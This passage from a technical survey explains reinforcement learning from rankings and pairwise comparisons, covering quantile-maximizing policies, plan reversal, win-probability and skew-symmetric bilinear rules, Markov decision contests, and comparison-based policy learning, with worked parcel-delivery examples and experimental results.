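Some methods use feedback that is less precise than a number. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) train reward models on graded answers such as "slightly better" and "tied". A plain choice between two responses would not record these distinctions.

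*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength of preference from response time, because people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. The method sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger utility gaps. Sorting within each person's answers prevents a generally quick person from appearing to have strong preferences about everything. The method uses only the order of the times, so it doesn't need a formula for converting seconds into utility gaps.

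In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% of the data. In the parcel example, knowing which gap is larger would show only whether the utility of "late" is above or below 0.5, which might not be enough to choose a route. With many episodes, the order of all the gaps can determine the utilities much more precisely.

Response times can mislead in the same way as errors, since they also depend on how easy a difference is to see. A reader may spot a spelling mistake in a second but need a minute to find the dangerous sentence in a page of medical advice. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest sorting texts of similar complexity separately, but this doesn't help when two equally complex pages differ in how easy their faults are to find.

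## Choosing by a quantile of the ranking

Gilbert and colleagues proposed a rule that chooses a policy using only a ranking of episodes, without added information such as payments, error rates or response times. Suppose each policy produces 100 episodes, ranked from worst to best. The rule compares the policies' episodes at a fixed rank, such as the 20th or the 50th, and picks the policy whose episode at that rank is best. The rank is a quantile, and $\tau$ (tau) is the share of episodes up to it. At $\tau = 0.5$ the quantile is the median.

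### Lower and upper quantiles

As before, the ranks run from 1 (worst) to $n$ (best), and $Q_\pi(k)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ produces an episode of rank $k$ or better. Let $F_\pi(k)$ be the probability of rank $k$ or worse. There are two versions of the quantile:

$$\underline{q}_\tau(\pi) = \min\{k : F_\pi(k) \ge \tau\}, \qquad \overline{q}_\tau(\pi) = \max\{k : Q_\pi(k) \ge 1-\tau\}.$$

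The lower quantile is the lowest rank that the policy's outcome falls at or below with probability at least $\tau$. The upper quantile is the highest rank that the outcome reaches or exceeds with probability at least $1-\tau$.

The lower and upper medians usually agree. They differ, for example, when a policy produces the worst, middle and best of three ranks with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The chance of the worst rank is 0.5, so the lower median is the worst rank. The chance of the middle rank or better is also 0.5, so the upper median is the middle rank. The halfway point falls exactly on the boundary between these two ranks, so either answer is defensible. Gilbert and colleagues show how to optimize each median.

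In the parcel example, where the shortcut has a 30% risk of loss, the two routes have these quantiles:

| Route | 0.2-quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | Late | Late |
| Shortcut | Lost | Early |

A robot that chooses by the median takes the shortcut, and one that chooses by the 0.2-quantile takes the main road. The choice changes at $\tau = 0.3$, the shortcut's risk of loss. The utility $b$ of a late parcel doesn't affect the choice, because a quantile is one of the possible outcomes rather than an average of them. To compare "late" with "early", the robot only needs their ranking.

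### What the choice of quantile expresses

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, worked out what someone's preferences must be like for this rule to describe them. The options are uncertain prospects, and the person may have no stated probabilities in mind. There are five axioms:

- **Ordering.** The person can rank all the options, with ties allowed.
- **Pivotal monotonicity.** Every option has a "pivotal" event whose outcome decides how good the option is. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference, provided that the better ones do not become worse than the pivotal outcome and the worse ones do not become better than it.
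- **Comparative probability.** If the person would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another, changing what happens in all other cases doesn't reverse this.
- **Non-degeneracy.** The person prefers at least one option to another.
- **Event continuity.** It is possible to divide events into pieces so small that adding one piece does not overturn certain strict preferences.

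Pivotal monotonicity is the main axiom behind choosing by a quantile. Suppose a route loses the parcel with probability 0.3, delivers it late with probability 0.4 and delivers it early with probability 0.3. For an owner who goes by the median, the late deliveries are pivotal. This owner wouldn't care if every lost parcel arrived late instead, or if every early parcel did. An owner who maximizes expected utility would care about both changes.

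Rostek proved that, under a technical condition on the outcomes, preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when the person maximizes a quantile. The preferences determine a single value of $\tau$ and determine the utilities only up to their order, so the theorem doesn't require a cardinal scale.

Quantiles can also be justified by what a ranking leaves out. Suppose a rule grades every lottery by naming an equally good certain outcome, and uses only the order of the outcomes and their probabilities. It has to grade the shortcut as either "lost" or "early", because stretching the scale between those two would move any grade strictly between them while leaving the lottery unchanged. If the rule also respects stochastic dominance, raising the chance of an early parcel can change the grade only once, from "lost" to "early", at a probability of $1-\tau$. Rostek cites a general theorem of this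 kind by the economist Christopher Chambers, which shows that quantiles are essentially the only such rules. The theorem covers rules that grade each lottery separately, so it doesn't exclude rules that compare lotteries two at a time.

The value of $\tau$ expresses an attitude to downside risk. The agent judges a policy by its worst possible outcome at $\tau = 0$ and by its best at $\tau = 1$. Rostek remarks that people who considered only the worst outcome would neither invest nor drive. Low values above 0 suit services that have to be reliable. For example, Gilbert and colleagues mention that Amazon optimizes its cloud services for 99.9% of cases instead of the average.

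In the parcel example, $\tau$ determines how much risk of loss is acceptable, as $b$ does under expected utility. Expected utility favours the shortcut when the risk is below $1-b$, and the quantile rule favours it when the risk is below $\tau$. The owner of the cake, with $b = 0.1$, would therefore want $\tau = 0.9$, and the owner of the passport, with $b = 0.95$, would want $\tau = 0.05$. Choosing $\tau$ thus supplies the information that the ranking lacked. With more ranks the two approaches differ, because utilities can set a different trade-off at every rank, while a single value of $\tau$ applies to all of them.

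### Searching for the best quantile

An agent with many possible policies can't compute the quantile of each. Gilbert and colleagues instead pick a rank in the middle of the ranking and find the policy with the highest chance of reaching that rank or a better one. If that chance is at least $1-\tau$, the best upper quantile is at this rank or above, and otherwise it is below. Each test halves the range of candidate ranks, and the program keeps the policy from the last test that met the threshold.

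With $\tau = 0.5$, the robot first considers "late or better". The main road achieves this with certainty, so the robot moves up to "early". The shortcut achieves that with probability 0.7, which is above 0.5, so the robot takes it. With $\tau = 0.2$, the robot would need a probability of 0.8, so the shortcut fails the second test and the robot takes the main road.

For the lower quantile, the program maximizes the chance of strictly beating a rank and checks whether that chance exceeds $1-\tau$. Once it finds the best achievable quantile, it must keep the policy that maximizes the chance of beating the rank just below it. Suppose one policy produces the worst and the best of three ranks with probability 0.5 each, and another produces the middle rank with probability 0.6 and the best with probability 0.4. The second has the better lower median, which is the middle rank. But the first has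 the higher chance of beating the middle rank, 0.5 against 0.4, so a program that maximized the chance of beating that rank would pick the wrong policy.

Each round halves the remaining levels, so a ranking with $n$ levels takes $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. A million levels take 20 rounds. On a numeric scale, the program can stop when the remaining range is narrower than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that takes 10 rounds.

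Each round is an ordinary expected-utility problem in which an episode is worth 1 if it meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. To solve it, the program works backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s,w)$ be the highest chance of success from state $s$ with wealth level $w$ after $t$ steps. At the end, $V_T(s,w)$ is 1 if $w$ meets the target and 0 otherwise. Before that,

$$V_t(s,w) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s', w \circ d),$$

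where $w \circ d$ is again the wealth level updated for what happened in the step.

The policy needs the wealth level because the best action can depend on it. Suppose the can-collecting robot has one search left and a target of three cans. A nearby room holds exactly one can, and a distant room holds two cans half the time and otherwise none. If the robot already has two cans, it should go to the nearby room, where it is certain to reach the target. If it has only one can, the nearby room would leave it short, so it should try the distant room. Its battery may be equally full in both cases, so a policy that depended only on the battery level couldn't make both choices.

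Gilbert and colleagues proved that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current step, state and wealth level. The amount of computation depends on the number of levels. The vase's three conditions triple the number of situations the program must evaluate. If every history has its own level, the program must evaluate every history.

### The experiments

Gilbert and colleagues timed the backward calculation on random problems with 250 to 2,250 states, five actions and five steps. The time rose with the number of states. They also tested the method on a data centre problem, where the agent decides at each step how many servers to run. With 30 servers this problem has 2,700 states, but it was much quicker to solve than random problems because its structure is more regular.

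Their last test compared a policy that maximizes the 0.1-quantile with one that maximizes the average, on a random problem with 100 states. They adjusted the rewards to make the results lopsided, as results often are in practice. The average-maximizing policy was risky because it had a low chance of a high reward. The quantile-maximizing policy secured the highest reward level that any policy could reach with a probability of about 90%.

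These tests show that the calculation is feasible and that the two criteria can lead to different behaviour. But the tests used numeric rewards. In the data-centre task, the reward combined service quality and power use into a single number, so someone had already decided how to weigh one against the other, which a ranking is meant to make unnecessary.

### Plans that reverse

An agent that follows the quantile rule can choose a plan and later abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the robot must cross a rough stretch, with a 20% chance of losing the parcel, before it reaches the fork between the two routes. Its designer has chosen the 0.4-quantile.

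| Decision point | Route | Chance of loss | 0.4-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Main road | 0.2 | Late |
| Depot | Shortcut | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 | Lost |
| Fork | Main road | 0 | Late |
| Fork | Shortcut | 0.3 | Early |

At the depot, the main road is better. If the parcel survives the rough stretch, the shortcut is better.

Expected utility never produces such a reversal, because the 20% risk is common to both plans and cancels out. The quantile rule violates the independence axiom and Colaço Carr and colleagues' weaker consistency condition. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that quantiles do not obey the law of iterated expectations. Averaging the possible averages after the first step gives the overall average, but the median of the possible medians may differ from the overall median.

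One response is to re-plan at every step. A robot that re-plans without foreseeing that it will change its mind sets out for the main road, then switches to the shortcut. This gives it a 44% risk of losing the parcel, which it would have rejected at the depot. Foresight can make matters worse. Suppose there is also an old track from the depot that loses the parcel 25% of the time and otherwise delivers late. If the robot knows it will switch at the fork, the 0.4-quantile of that journey is "lost", so it takes the old track. But going to the fork and then taking the main road would lose the parcel only 20% of the time and otherwise also deliver late. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) gives a similar example for a different decision rule.

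Gilbert and colleagues instead use resolute choice, in which the agent makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. Jaffray objects that comparing all complete plans may take too much computation and that people may be unable to follow a plan they no longer consider best. The search over ranks reduces the first problem, and a robot can follow the plan regardless. But an owner who accepts a 40% risk of loss may want to know why the robot turned down a 30% risk at the fork.

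By the time the robot reaches the fork, it has already used up part of its tolerance for loss. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent can follow the best plan by changing its quantile level as it goes. At the depot the robot tolerates a 40% chance of loss, and the rough stretch accounts for 20 percentage points of that. The remaining 20 points, spread over the 80% of journeys that reach the fork, leave a tolerance of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the shortcut's 30% risk is too high. On this view, the mistake was to use 0.4 at both points. Whether that settles the matter depends on whether a danger that has passed should still count, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

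Jaffray offers a compromise that treats the decision-maker at different times as several selves who can cooperate. In the weakest arrangement, each self may take any action that belongs to at least one undominated plan. This stops anyone from exploiting the selves through a series of losing trades, but their combined choices can still be dominated. The selves can prevent this by cooperating more closely and choosing only among complete plans already known to be undominated. Gilbert and colleagues left such compromises to future work.

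The choice of response matters a great deal in investment. He, Jiang and Kou (2020), in *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization*, studied an investor who can trade at any moment and cares about a quantile of final wealth. For the median, sticking to the initial plan can mean holding arbitrarily large amounts of risky assets, and constant re-planning leads to unlimited risk near the end. They preferred a plan that the investor would never later want to abandon. Among the strategies they considered, such a plan includes risky assets for the median, includes none for lower quantiles, and does not exist for higher ones.

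Changing the criterion can also remove the inconsistency. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* applies the quantile one period at a time. With $\tau = 0.4$, a robot using this criterion would value its position at the fork as "early". From the depot, it would see a 20% chance of "lost" and an 80% chance of "early", so it would value the whole journey as "early" too. Its plans never reverse, but it takes a route that loses the parcel 44% of the time. The model also adds up utilities over time, so it needs more than a ranking.

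### Tasks that never end

For tasks without a final step, the standard theory of expected discounted reward guarantees an optimal policy whose rule for each state never changes. Gilbert and colleagues show that this guarantee fails for the quantile criterion. In their example, an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or gamble. The gamble has a 10% chance of giving a reward of 1 and letting the agent choose again, and a 90% chance of giving a reward of −1 and ending all further rewards. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent maximizes the 0.95-quantile, which makes it very willing to take risks.

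Always gambling gives a 0.95-quantile of 0.1, and always taking the reward gives 1. Gambling once and then taking the reward gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A single win has a 10% chance, which is high enough to raise the 0.95-quantile, but two wins in a row have only a 1% chance, which is too low. The agent therefore has to behave differently on its second visit to the same state. If it can remember its total so far, a fixed rule is enough when rewards are undiscounted and never positive, or never negative with a limit on the best achievable quantile.

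### Outcomes beyond the quantile

The most serious objection to the rule is that it ignores how bad the worse outcomes are. A robot that goes by the median would take a shortcut that lost the parcel 49% of the time. If the bad outcome were an injured pedestrian instead of a lost parcel, the median would be the same. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 reduces the danger, but the rule still ignores bad outcomes that happen in just under 1% of cases.

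Financial firms face the same difficulty with value-at-risk, which is a quantile of gains or losses. A common alternative is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average of all the outcomes in the worst part of the distribution. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes it as the average of the tail quantiles. But computing an average requires numerical utilities. The worst half of the shortcut's outcomes consists of 0.3 "lost" and 0.2 "early", so its average utility is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, while the main road's is $b$. To compare them, the robot would have to know whether $b$ is above 0.4, which it cannot infer from the ranking.

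Rostek accepts the limitation and advises against quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters. Quantiles are better suited to ordered categories with no meaningful distances between them, such as school grades, or to cases where the designer wants a choice that doesn't depend on doubtful utilities. A quantile is also easy to check. If a route's lower 0.2-quantile is "late", it should lose fewer than 20% of parcels in the long run, and the owner can count the lost parcels. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024) note in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* that banking regulators have kept value-at-risk for some purposes because it is easy to test against past data.

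### Ties and the choice of level

With three ranks, a quantile can take only three values, so it sorts all policies into at most three groups. The guarded shortcut, which never loses a parcel, dominates both original routes, but it ties with the unguarded shortcut at the median and with the main road at the 0.2-quantile. Rostek shows that ties are rare when payoffs can take any value, but rankings made by people tend to have few levels.

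To break ties, the robot can discard dominated policies first or compare tied policies at a second quantile. If the two shortcuts tie at the median, the guarded one is better at the 0.2-quantile, because its outcome there is "late", which ranks above the other's "lost".

A particular $\tau$ is harder to justify, and the choice can have serious consequences. Li and colleagues applied their method to women with HIV who were deciding when to begin treatment. Treatment protects the immune system but can increase the risk of heart disease. For a 60-year-old with a CD4 count (a measure of immune strength) of 200, the advice was to wait if she was more averse to risk and to begin if she was less averse.

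Li and colleagues reply that nobody has to fix the level in advance. A single run of their algorithm finds the best achievable result for every quantile, so a doctor and patient can see what each level offers before they choose. The algorithm adds up numeric rewards, but with a ranking one can similarly calculate the highest chance of reaching each rank. For the parcel's two original routes, that is 1 for "late or better" and 0.7 for "early". The owner then sees that trying for an early delivery carries a 30% risk of loss, and can decide whether to accept it. That decision is a comparison of lotteries, which the ranking alone doesn't settle.

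### When the probabilities are unknown

The original algorithm needs the transition probabilities. In the same year, *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presented a method that instead learns a policy by trial and error. Hau and colleagues later gave the first such method proven to find the best policy for a quantile. They warn against considering only policies that depend on the current state alone, because every optimal policy may depend on the history.

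Learning is difficult because a small error can change a quantile abruptly. Suppose the designer sets $\tau$ at 0.31. The shortcut's true risk of loss is 0.3, so its quantile is "early". If the robot estimates the risk at 0.32, the quantile becomes "lost", whereas an average would hardly change.

*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) encourages exploration by having the agent plan for the most favourable transition probabilities close to its current estimates. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, August 2026) makes the planning more stable by averaging the quantiles just below the target level. It proves that the average shortfall per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero.

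The guarantee includes a one-off term that depends on the margin between $\tau$ and the chance of doing worse than the quantile. In the example the margin is 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01, so the term is of the order of $e^{0.31/0.01} = e^{31}$, or about 29 trillion. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but they also proved that a small margin makes some problems harder for every learning method. Smoothing has another drawback for anyone who starts from a ranking, because "lost" and "early" can't be averaged without utilities.

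They also proved that computing the exact quantile of a fixed policy is PP-hard, even with two states and one action. PP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Numeric rewards can add up to a different total for almost every history, and the number of histories can double with each step. A ranking with few levels, such as the vase's three conditions, avoids this growth in the number of totals.

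## Choosing the policy that wins more often

A quantile depends on a single point of a policy's outcome distribution. Another rule uses the whole distribution and still needs only the ranking and the probabilities. Imagine running two policies once each, independently, and comparing the two episodes. The rule prefers the policy whose episode is more likely to rank higher. If ties count one half, the win probability of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is

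$$W(\pi,\pi') = \Pr(h \succ h') + \tfrac12 \Pr(h \sim h'),$$

where $h$ is an episode from $\pi$ and $h'$ an independent episode from $\pi'$. The two policies' win probabilities add up to 1, so the rule prefers $\pi$ when $W(\pi,\pi')$ is above 0.5.

In the parcel example, the main road always delivers late. The shortcut delivers early 70% of the time, which is better, and loses the parcel 30% of the time, which is worse. Its win probability is 0.7, so the robot takes the shortcut whether it is carrying the cake or the passport.

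The rule also respects stochastic dominance, because a policy that dominates another always has a win probability above one half against it. The guarded shortcut tied with the unguarded one at the median, although the guarded one never loses a parcel. Its win probability against the unguarded shortcut is 0.545, so the guarded shortcut wins. That figure is the sum of 0.7 × 0.3 for early against lost, 0.3 × 0.3 for late against lost, and half of 0.7 × 0.7 for ties between two early parcels.

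### Cycles from a perfect ranking

Suppose an expert has ranked nine episodes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). Each of three policies produces three of these episodes, with probability 1/3 apiece.

| Policy | Episodes | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | Y |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | Z |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | X |

There are nine equally likely ways to pair an episode from X with one from Y. Episode 9 beats all three of Y's episodes, while episodes 2 and 4 each beat only episode 1, so X wins five of the nine pairings. Y beats Z by the same margin, and Z beats X.

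May's students gave circular answers when they compared the options themselves. Here the expert's ranking is not circular, and a circle appears only when the rule extends that ranking to policies. Other rules avoid this problem, such as ranking policies by their median, which puts Y first (6), then Z (5), then X (4).

### A mixture that no policy beats

Game theorists would treat the choice as a contest between two players. Each picks a policy, and the player with the higher-ranked episode wins. With X, Y and Z, this is a version of rock-paper-scissors, and the solution is likewise to choose one of the three at random, with equal probability, before the run begins. Against X, a player using this mixture wins half the time after drawing X, 4/9 of the time after drawing Y and 5/9 after drawing Z, for an average of one half. The same average holds against Y and Z, so no policy beats the mixture.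 John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every finite contest of this kind has at least one unbeaten mixture.

When policies beat each other by unequal margins, the unbeaten mixture gives them unequal weights. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, by Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, gives an example with three unusual dice. Die A beats B 69% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 58% of the time. The unbeaten mixture rolls A and B with probability 3/13 each and C with probability 7/13. C has the largest share because it beats A, the die that wins by the largest margin.

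The argument for a mixture is strong when a real opponent might exploit a predictable choice, but a parcel's owner has no opponent. The mixture of X, Y and Z wins only half the time against each of the three, so it is no better than any of them in a direct comparison. Its one advantage is that no alternative beats it more than half the time. It is debatable whether that is a good enough reason to let chance pick the policy.

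Averaging also avoids cycles. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, score each action by its average win probability against all the others. These averages are single numbers, so they can't form a cycle, but they depend on which alternatives are available. X, Y and Z all average one half. If someone adds a second policy identical to Y, X beats two of its three rivals, its average rises to 14/27, and it becomes the best choice. The unbeaten mixture doesn't have this weakness because it can split Y's one-third probability between the two copies.

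### One fixed opponent

Cycles also disappear if every policy faces the same opponent. An episode's utility is then its chance of beating an episode from that opponent, and the policy with the highest expected utility wins most often. The agent can find this policy with any standard method for MDPs.

The choice of opponent, however, supplies the number that the ranking left out. On the scale where a lost parcel has utility 0 and an early one utility 1, different opponents give a late parcel these utilities:

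| Opponent | Utility of a late parcel | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.5 | Shortcut |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | Shortcut |
| Courier who delivers 10% early and loses 90% | 0.9 | Main road |

Against the careless courier, a late parcel wins 90% of the time, so delivering early gains little. The shortcut wins only 80% of the time because the parcel sometimes gets lost that way too.

Weng proposed a fixed opponent, called a reference point, for tasks in which the expert has ordered the step rewards but not the episodes. Weng argued that without one, the comparison can run in cycles and so can't define a rational preference. When all rewards are zero or better, a reward's value is the number of non-zero rewards in the reference point that it equals or exceeds, with later ones discounted.

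In the earlier two-state process, always choosing $a$ earns two small rewards after discounting. If this policy is the reference, a big reward and a small one both have a value of 2, since each is at least as good as both of the policy's small rewards. Action $b$ is better only if a big reward is worth more than 1.25 times a small one, so the agent chooses $a$. If the reference is always choosing $b$, which earns 1.6 big rewards and no small ones, a big reward has a value of 1.6 and a small one has a value of 0. The agent then chooses $b$, so each policy is best when it is the reference.

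A designer therefore needs a reason for picking a particular reference. For a robot crossing dangerous ground, Weng suggests a path the designer considers acceptable, described by how often it meets each level of risk. For a strategy game, the reference could be the recorded play of a good human player, and for a system already in operation, the current policy. Weng also suggests using the policy with the highest expected reward as the reference when the agent will act only once or a few times, because a high average matters less over few runs.

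### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

The win rule belongs to a larger family that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied. Instead of giving each episode a utility, one gives each pair of episodes a number $\varphi(h,h')$ for how strongly the person prefers the first to the second. Swapping the episodes changes only the sign, which is what "skew-symmetric" means. To compare two lotteries $L$ and $M$, one takes the average over all pairs:

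$$\varphi(L,M) = \sum_{h,h'} L(h)\,M(h')\,\varphi(h,h').$$

The person prefers $L$ if the result is positive. The formula is "bilinear" because it is linear in the probabilities of each lottery. Several familiar rules are special cases:

| Value of $\varphi(h,h')$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| $u(h) - u(h')$ | Highest expected utility |
| 1 if only $h$ reaches a target, −1 if only $h'$ does, otherwise 0 | Highest chance of reaching the target |
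| 1 if $h$ ranks higher, −1 if it ranks lower, 0 for a tie | Highest win probability |

The last two need only a ranking of episodes, plus a target for the second of them. In general, $\varphi$ contains cardinal information, and it can also represent circular preferences between single episodes.

Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues applied this theory to MDPs with a fixed number of steps in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*. Their method, called a double oracle, avoids listing every policy. It starts with a few policies, finds a mixture that none of them beats, and searches for the policy that does best against that mixture. Each search is easy because the mixture is fixed. If the new policy beats the mixture, the method adds it to the list and repeats. With the nine episodes, it might begin with X and find that Z beats it. Z is then the best choice on a list of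 X and Z, but Y beats Z. With all three on the list, the method finds the equal mixture and stops because no policy beats it.

The double oracle needs the transition probabilities and must store every policy in the mixture. Gilbert and colleagues removed both requirements in their later paper. Their agent records how often each final outcome has occurred and treats this record as its opponent. At the end of an episode, its reward is the average of $\varphi$ between the new outcome and the recorded ones. The agent learns from these rewards by trial and error, and the record changes more slowly than the policy so that the agent has time to adapt. Gilbert and colleagues proved that the frequencies in the record approach those of an unbeaten mixture.

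The win rule was tested on a simulated car race in which driving faster raises the risk of leaving the track. Any finish ranks above elimination, and a faster finish ranks above a slower one. For comparison, three other agents trained on numeric rewards, with a penalty equal to the finishing time and a fixed penalty for elimination.

| Agent | Eliminated | Average finishing time | Win rule's probability of beating it |
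|---|---|---|---|
| Win rule | 41% | 5.29 | – |
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 0.505 |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 0.57 |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 0.60 |

The last column counts ties as one half. The agent with the win rule was at least as likely to win as any other agent, and nobody had to tune a penalty. However, it left the track in two out of five races. That may suit a driver who cares only about beating rivals on the same circuit, but it would suit few others.

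The win rule can also make an agent reverse its plan, as quantiles do. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent must follow Z or may choose between X and Y. If the toss allows a choice, X is then better because it beats Y five times in nine. Before the toss, however, planning to choose Y is better and wins 37 times in 72, because either plan's episode may be compared with one from Z, and Y usually beats Z while X usually loses to it.

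Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) studied how this affects planning in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*. The usual method of working backwards relies on every part of a best plan also being best, which skew-symmetric bilinear utility doesn't guarantee. They proved that finding the best plan without randomness is NP-hard. If the plan may choose at random, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

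### Markov decision contests

All these methods assume that an episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that may continue indefinitely. Its model, the Markov decision contest, is an MDP with a preference margin instead of a reward function. The margin $M((s,a),(s',a'))$ measures how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ than action $a'$ in state $s'$.

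Here the person compares single steps, each consisting of a state and an action, rather than whole episodes, and has to supply the size of every margin as well as its direction. If every margin equals the difference between the two steps' rewards, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. Margins can also be circular, for example when one step beats another by winning on two of three criteria.

Let $x^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of all steps, in the long run, in which policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Write $y$ and $z$ for two steps, each a pair of a state and an action. Then $\pi$ is optimal if its average margin against any rival $\rho$ is zero or more:

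$$\sum_{y,z} M(y,z)\,x^{\pi}(y)\,x^{\rho}(z) \ge 0.$$

In other words, if one draws a random step from each policy's behaviour, the average margin doesn't favour the rival. An optimal policy is again an unbeaten mixture, but of steps instead of episodes.

Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that some optimal policy is stationary, meaning its action probabilities depend only on the current state. It may have to choose actions at random. The proof assumes that under any fixed rule for choosing actions, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. If a policy with memory can achieve long-run shares $x(s,a)$, a stationary policy can then match them by choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$.

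The shares also make the problem easier to solve. With 90 states and 10 actions, as in the server example, there are $10^{90}$ stationary policies without randomness, far too many to compare one by one. But the shares only have to add up to 1 and satisfy one balance equation per state, because in the long run an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. The search for the strongest rival is a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Linear programming theory makes it possible to combine this search with the choice of policy in a single program with 991 unknowns and 1,891 constraints, which a computer can solve easily.

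For problems with too many states to list, Colaço Carr and colleagues developed an iterative method called Hedged Policy Iteration. It begins with a policy that chooses every action equally often and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate how often the current policy visits each state and takes each action.
2. Score every action by how its long-run consequences compare with random steps from the current policy's own behaviour.
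3. Raise the probability of actions with high scores and lower the rest.

The successive policies may cycle, so the method returns a policy whose shares are averaged over all rounds. The upper bound on this policy's worst possible loss to a rival is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The researchers tested two versions of their method on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps and compared them with an existing method that receives feedback only at the end of a run. Eleven tasks used margins calculated from ordinary rewards. On these, one version learned significantly faster than the existing method on seven tasks and slower on one, and the other learned faster on six and slower on one. Both versions learned faster on the other two tasks, which had circular preferences. In one of these, a walking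 robot's height is preferred to its speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each.

The existing method spreads its feedback evenly over all the steps of an episode, so good and bad actions in the same episode get equal credit. Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps they averaged the feedback over, and found that averaging over more steps made learning worse in most tasks. Comparing whole episodes is less work for the expert, but the agent then has to learn which actions made one episode better than another.

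### Learning from comparisons alone

Yu tackles this problem without numeric margins. The agent makes eight runs from the same starting state. At a given time step, a judge compares every pair of runs that are still going, looking only at what happens from that step onwards. An action's credit is the number of comparisons its run wins minus the number it loses, divided by the number of opponents. A run that beats five others and loses to two gives its action a credit of 3/7. The agent then becomes more likely to take actions with positive credit and less likely to take actions with negative credit.

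Since all the runs come from the agent's current policy, the agent is always competing with itself. Methods of this type usually weight an action by the total reward that follows it. Yu proved that, on average, comparisons replace this total, $G$, with

$$c_t\,\bigl[\Pr(G' < G) - \Pr(G' > G)\bigr],$$

where $G'$ is the corresponding total for an independent run that is still going at step $t$, and $c_t$ is the chance that at least one of the other seven runs has lasted that long. If a run has a 10% chance of lasting until step $t$, then $c_t = 1 - 0.9^7$, or about 0.52, so the agent learns more slowly from steps that few runs reach.

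When nothing happens by chance, an optimal policy is stable under this update. If a little probability shifts to a worse action, the update reduces that action's probability again. When outcomes depend on chance, the update favours actions that win more often, even if their average reward is lower.

Two runs may be in very different states at the same time step, so comparing them may partly reflect luck in reaching a good state. Yu therefore trained a second network, a critic, to predict each comparison from the two states alone. Subtracting this prediction from the actual comparison gives a better measure of the action's own contribution.

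In the main experiments, a program answered the comparisons using each task's built-in reward, which the agent could not see. The table shows final scores averaged over ten training runs; higher is better. The third column of scores comes from a similar method that uses the numeric rewards. The last column comes from an agent trained with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons | Comparisons and critic | Numeric rewards | Learned reward model |
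|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 1,481 | 2,196 | 1,622 | 2,371 |
| Hopping robot | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,914 | 1,827 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 262 | 258 | 252 | 205 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −128 | −86 | −129 | −208 |

None of the differences between comparisons and the similar numeric method was statistically significant, but the results varied so much that Yu could establish equivalence only for the spacecraft task. The learned reward model did significantly worse on the spacecraft task. Its step rewards predicted only about 70% of the comparisons there, compared with at least 99% for the two robots.

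PPO, a stronger and widely used numeric method that also learns to estimate future reward, scored 4,488 with the running robot, about twice the score of comparisons combined with a critic. With the spacecraft, it scored 235, less than comparisons alone.

Eight runs make 28 pairs at every time step, so the two million steps of spacecraft training could take up to seven million comparisons. Without the critic, the agent did about as well when the judge compared the runs only at every tenth step, but that still leaves up to 700,000 comparisons, which only a program can supply. The agent also needs a simulator that can return to the same starting state.

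Wrong answers do more harm in clear cases than in near-ties. When Yu reversed a random 25% of the answers, the spacecraft score fell from 262 to 70. When the same share of errors occurred mainly in near-ties, the score was 258. The critic kept the score at 259 despite the random errors.

### Training with a language-model judge

These experiments could not show whether comparisons help when nobody has written a suitable reward. Yu therefore added a requirement that the spacecraft finish on the left half of the landing pad, which the built-in reward ignores. Yu gave a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the goal and the requirement in plain English. Every 20 steps, the model ranked descriptions of how the remaining runs continued.

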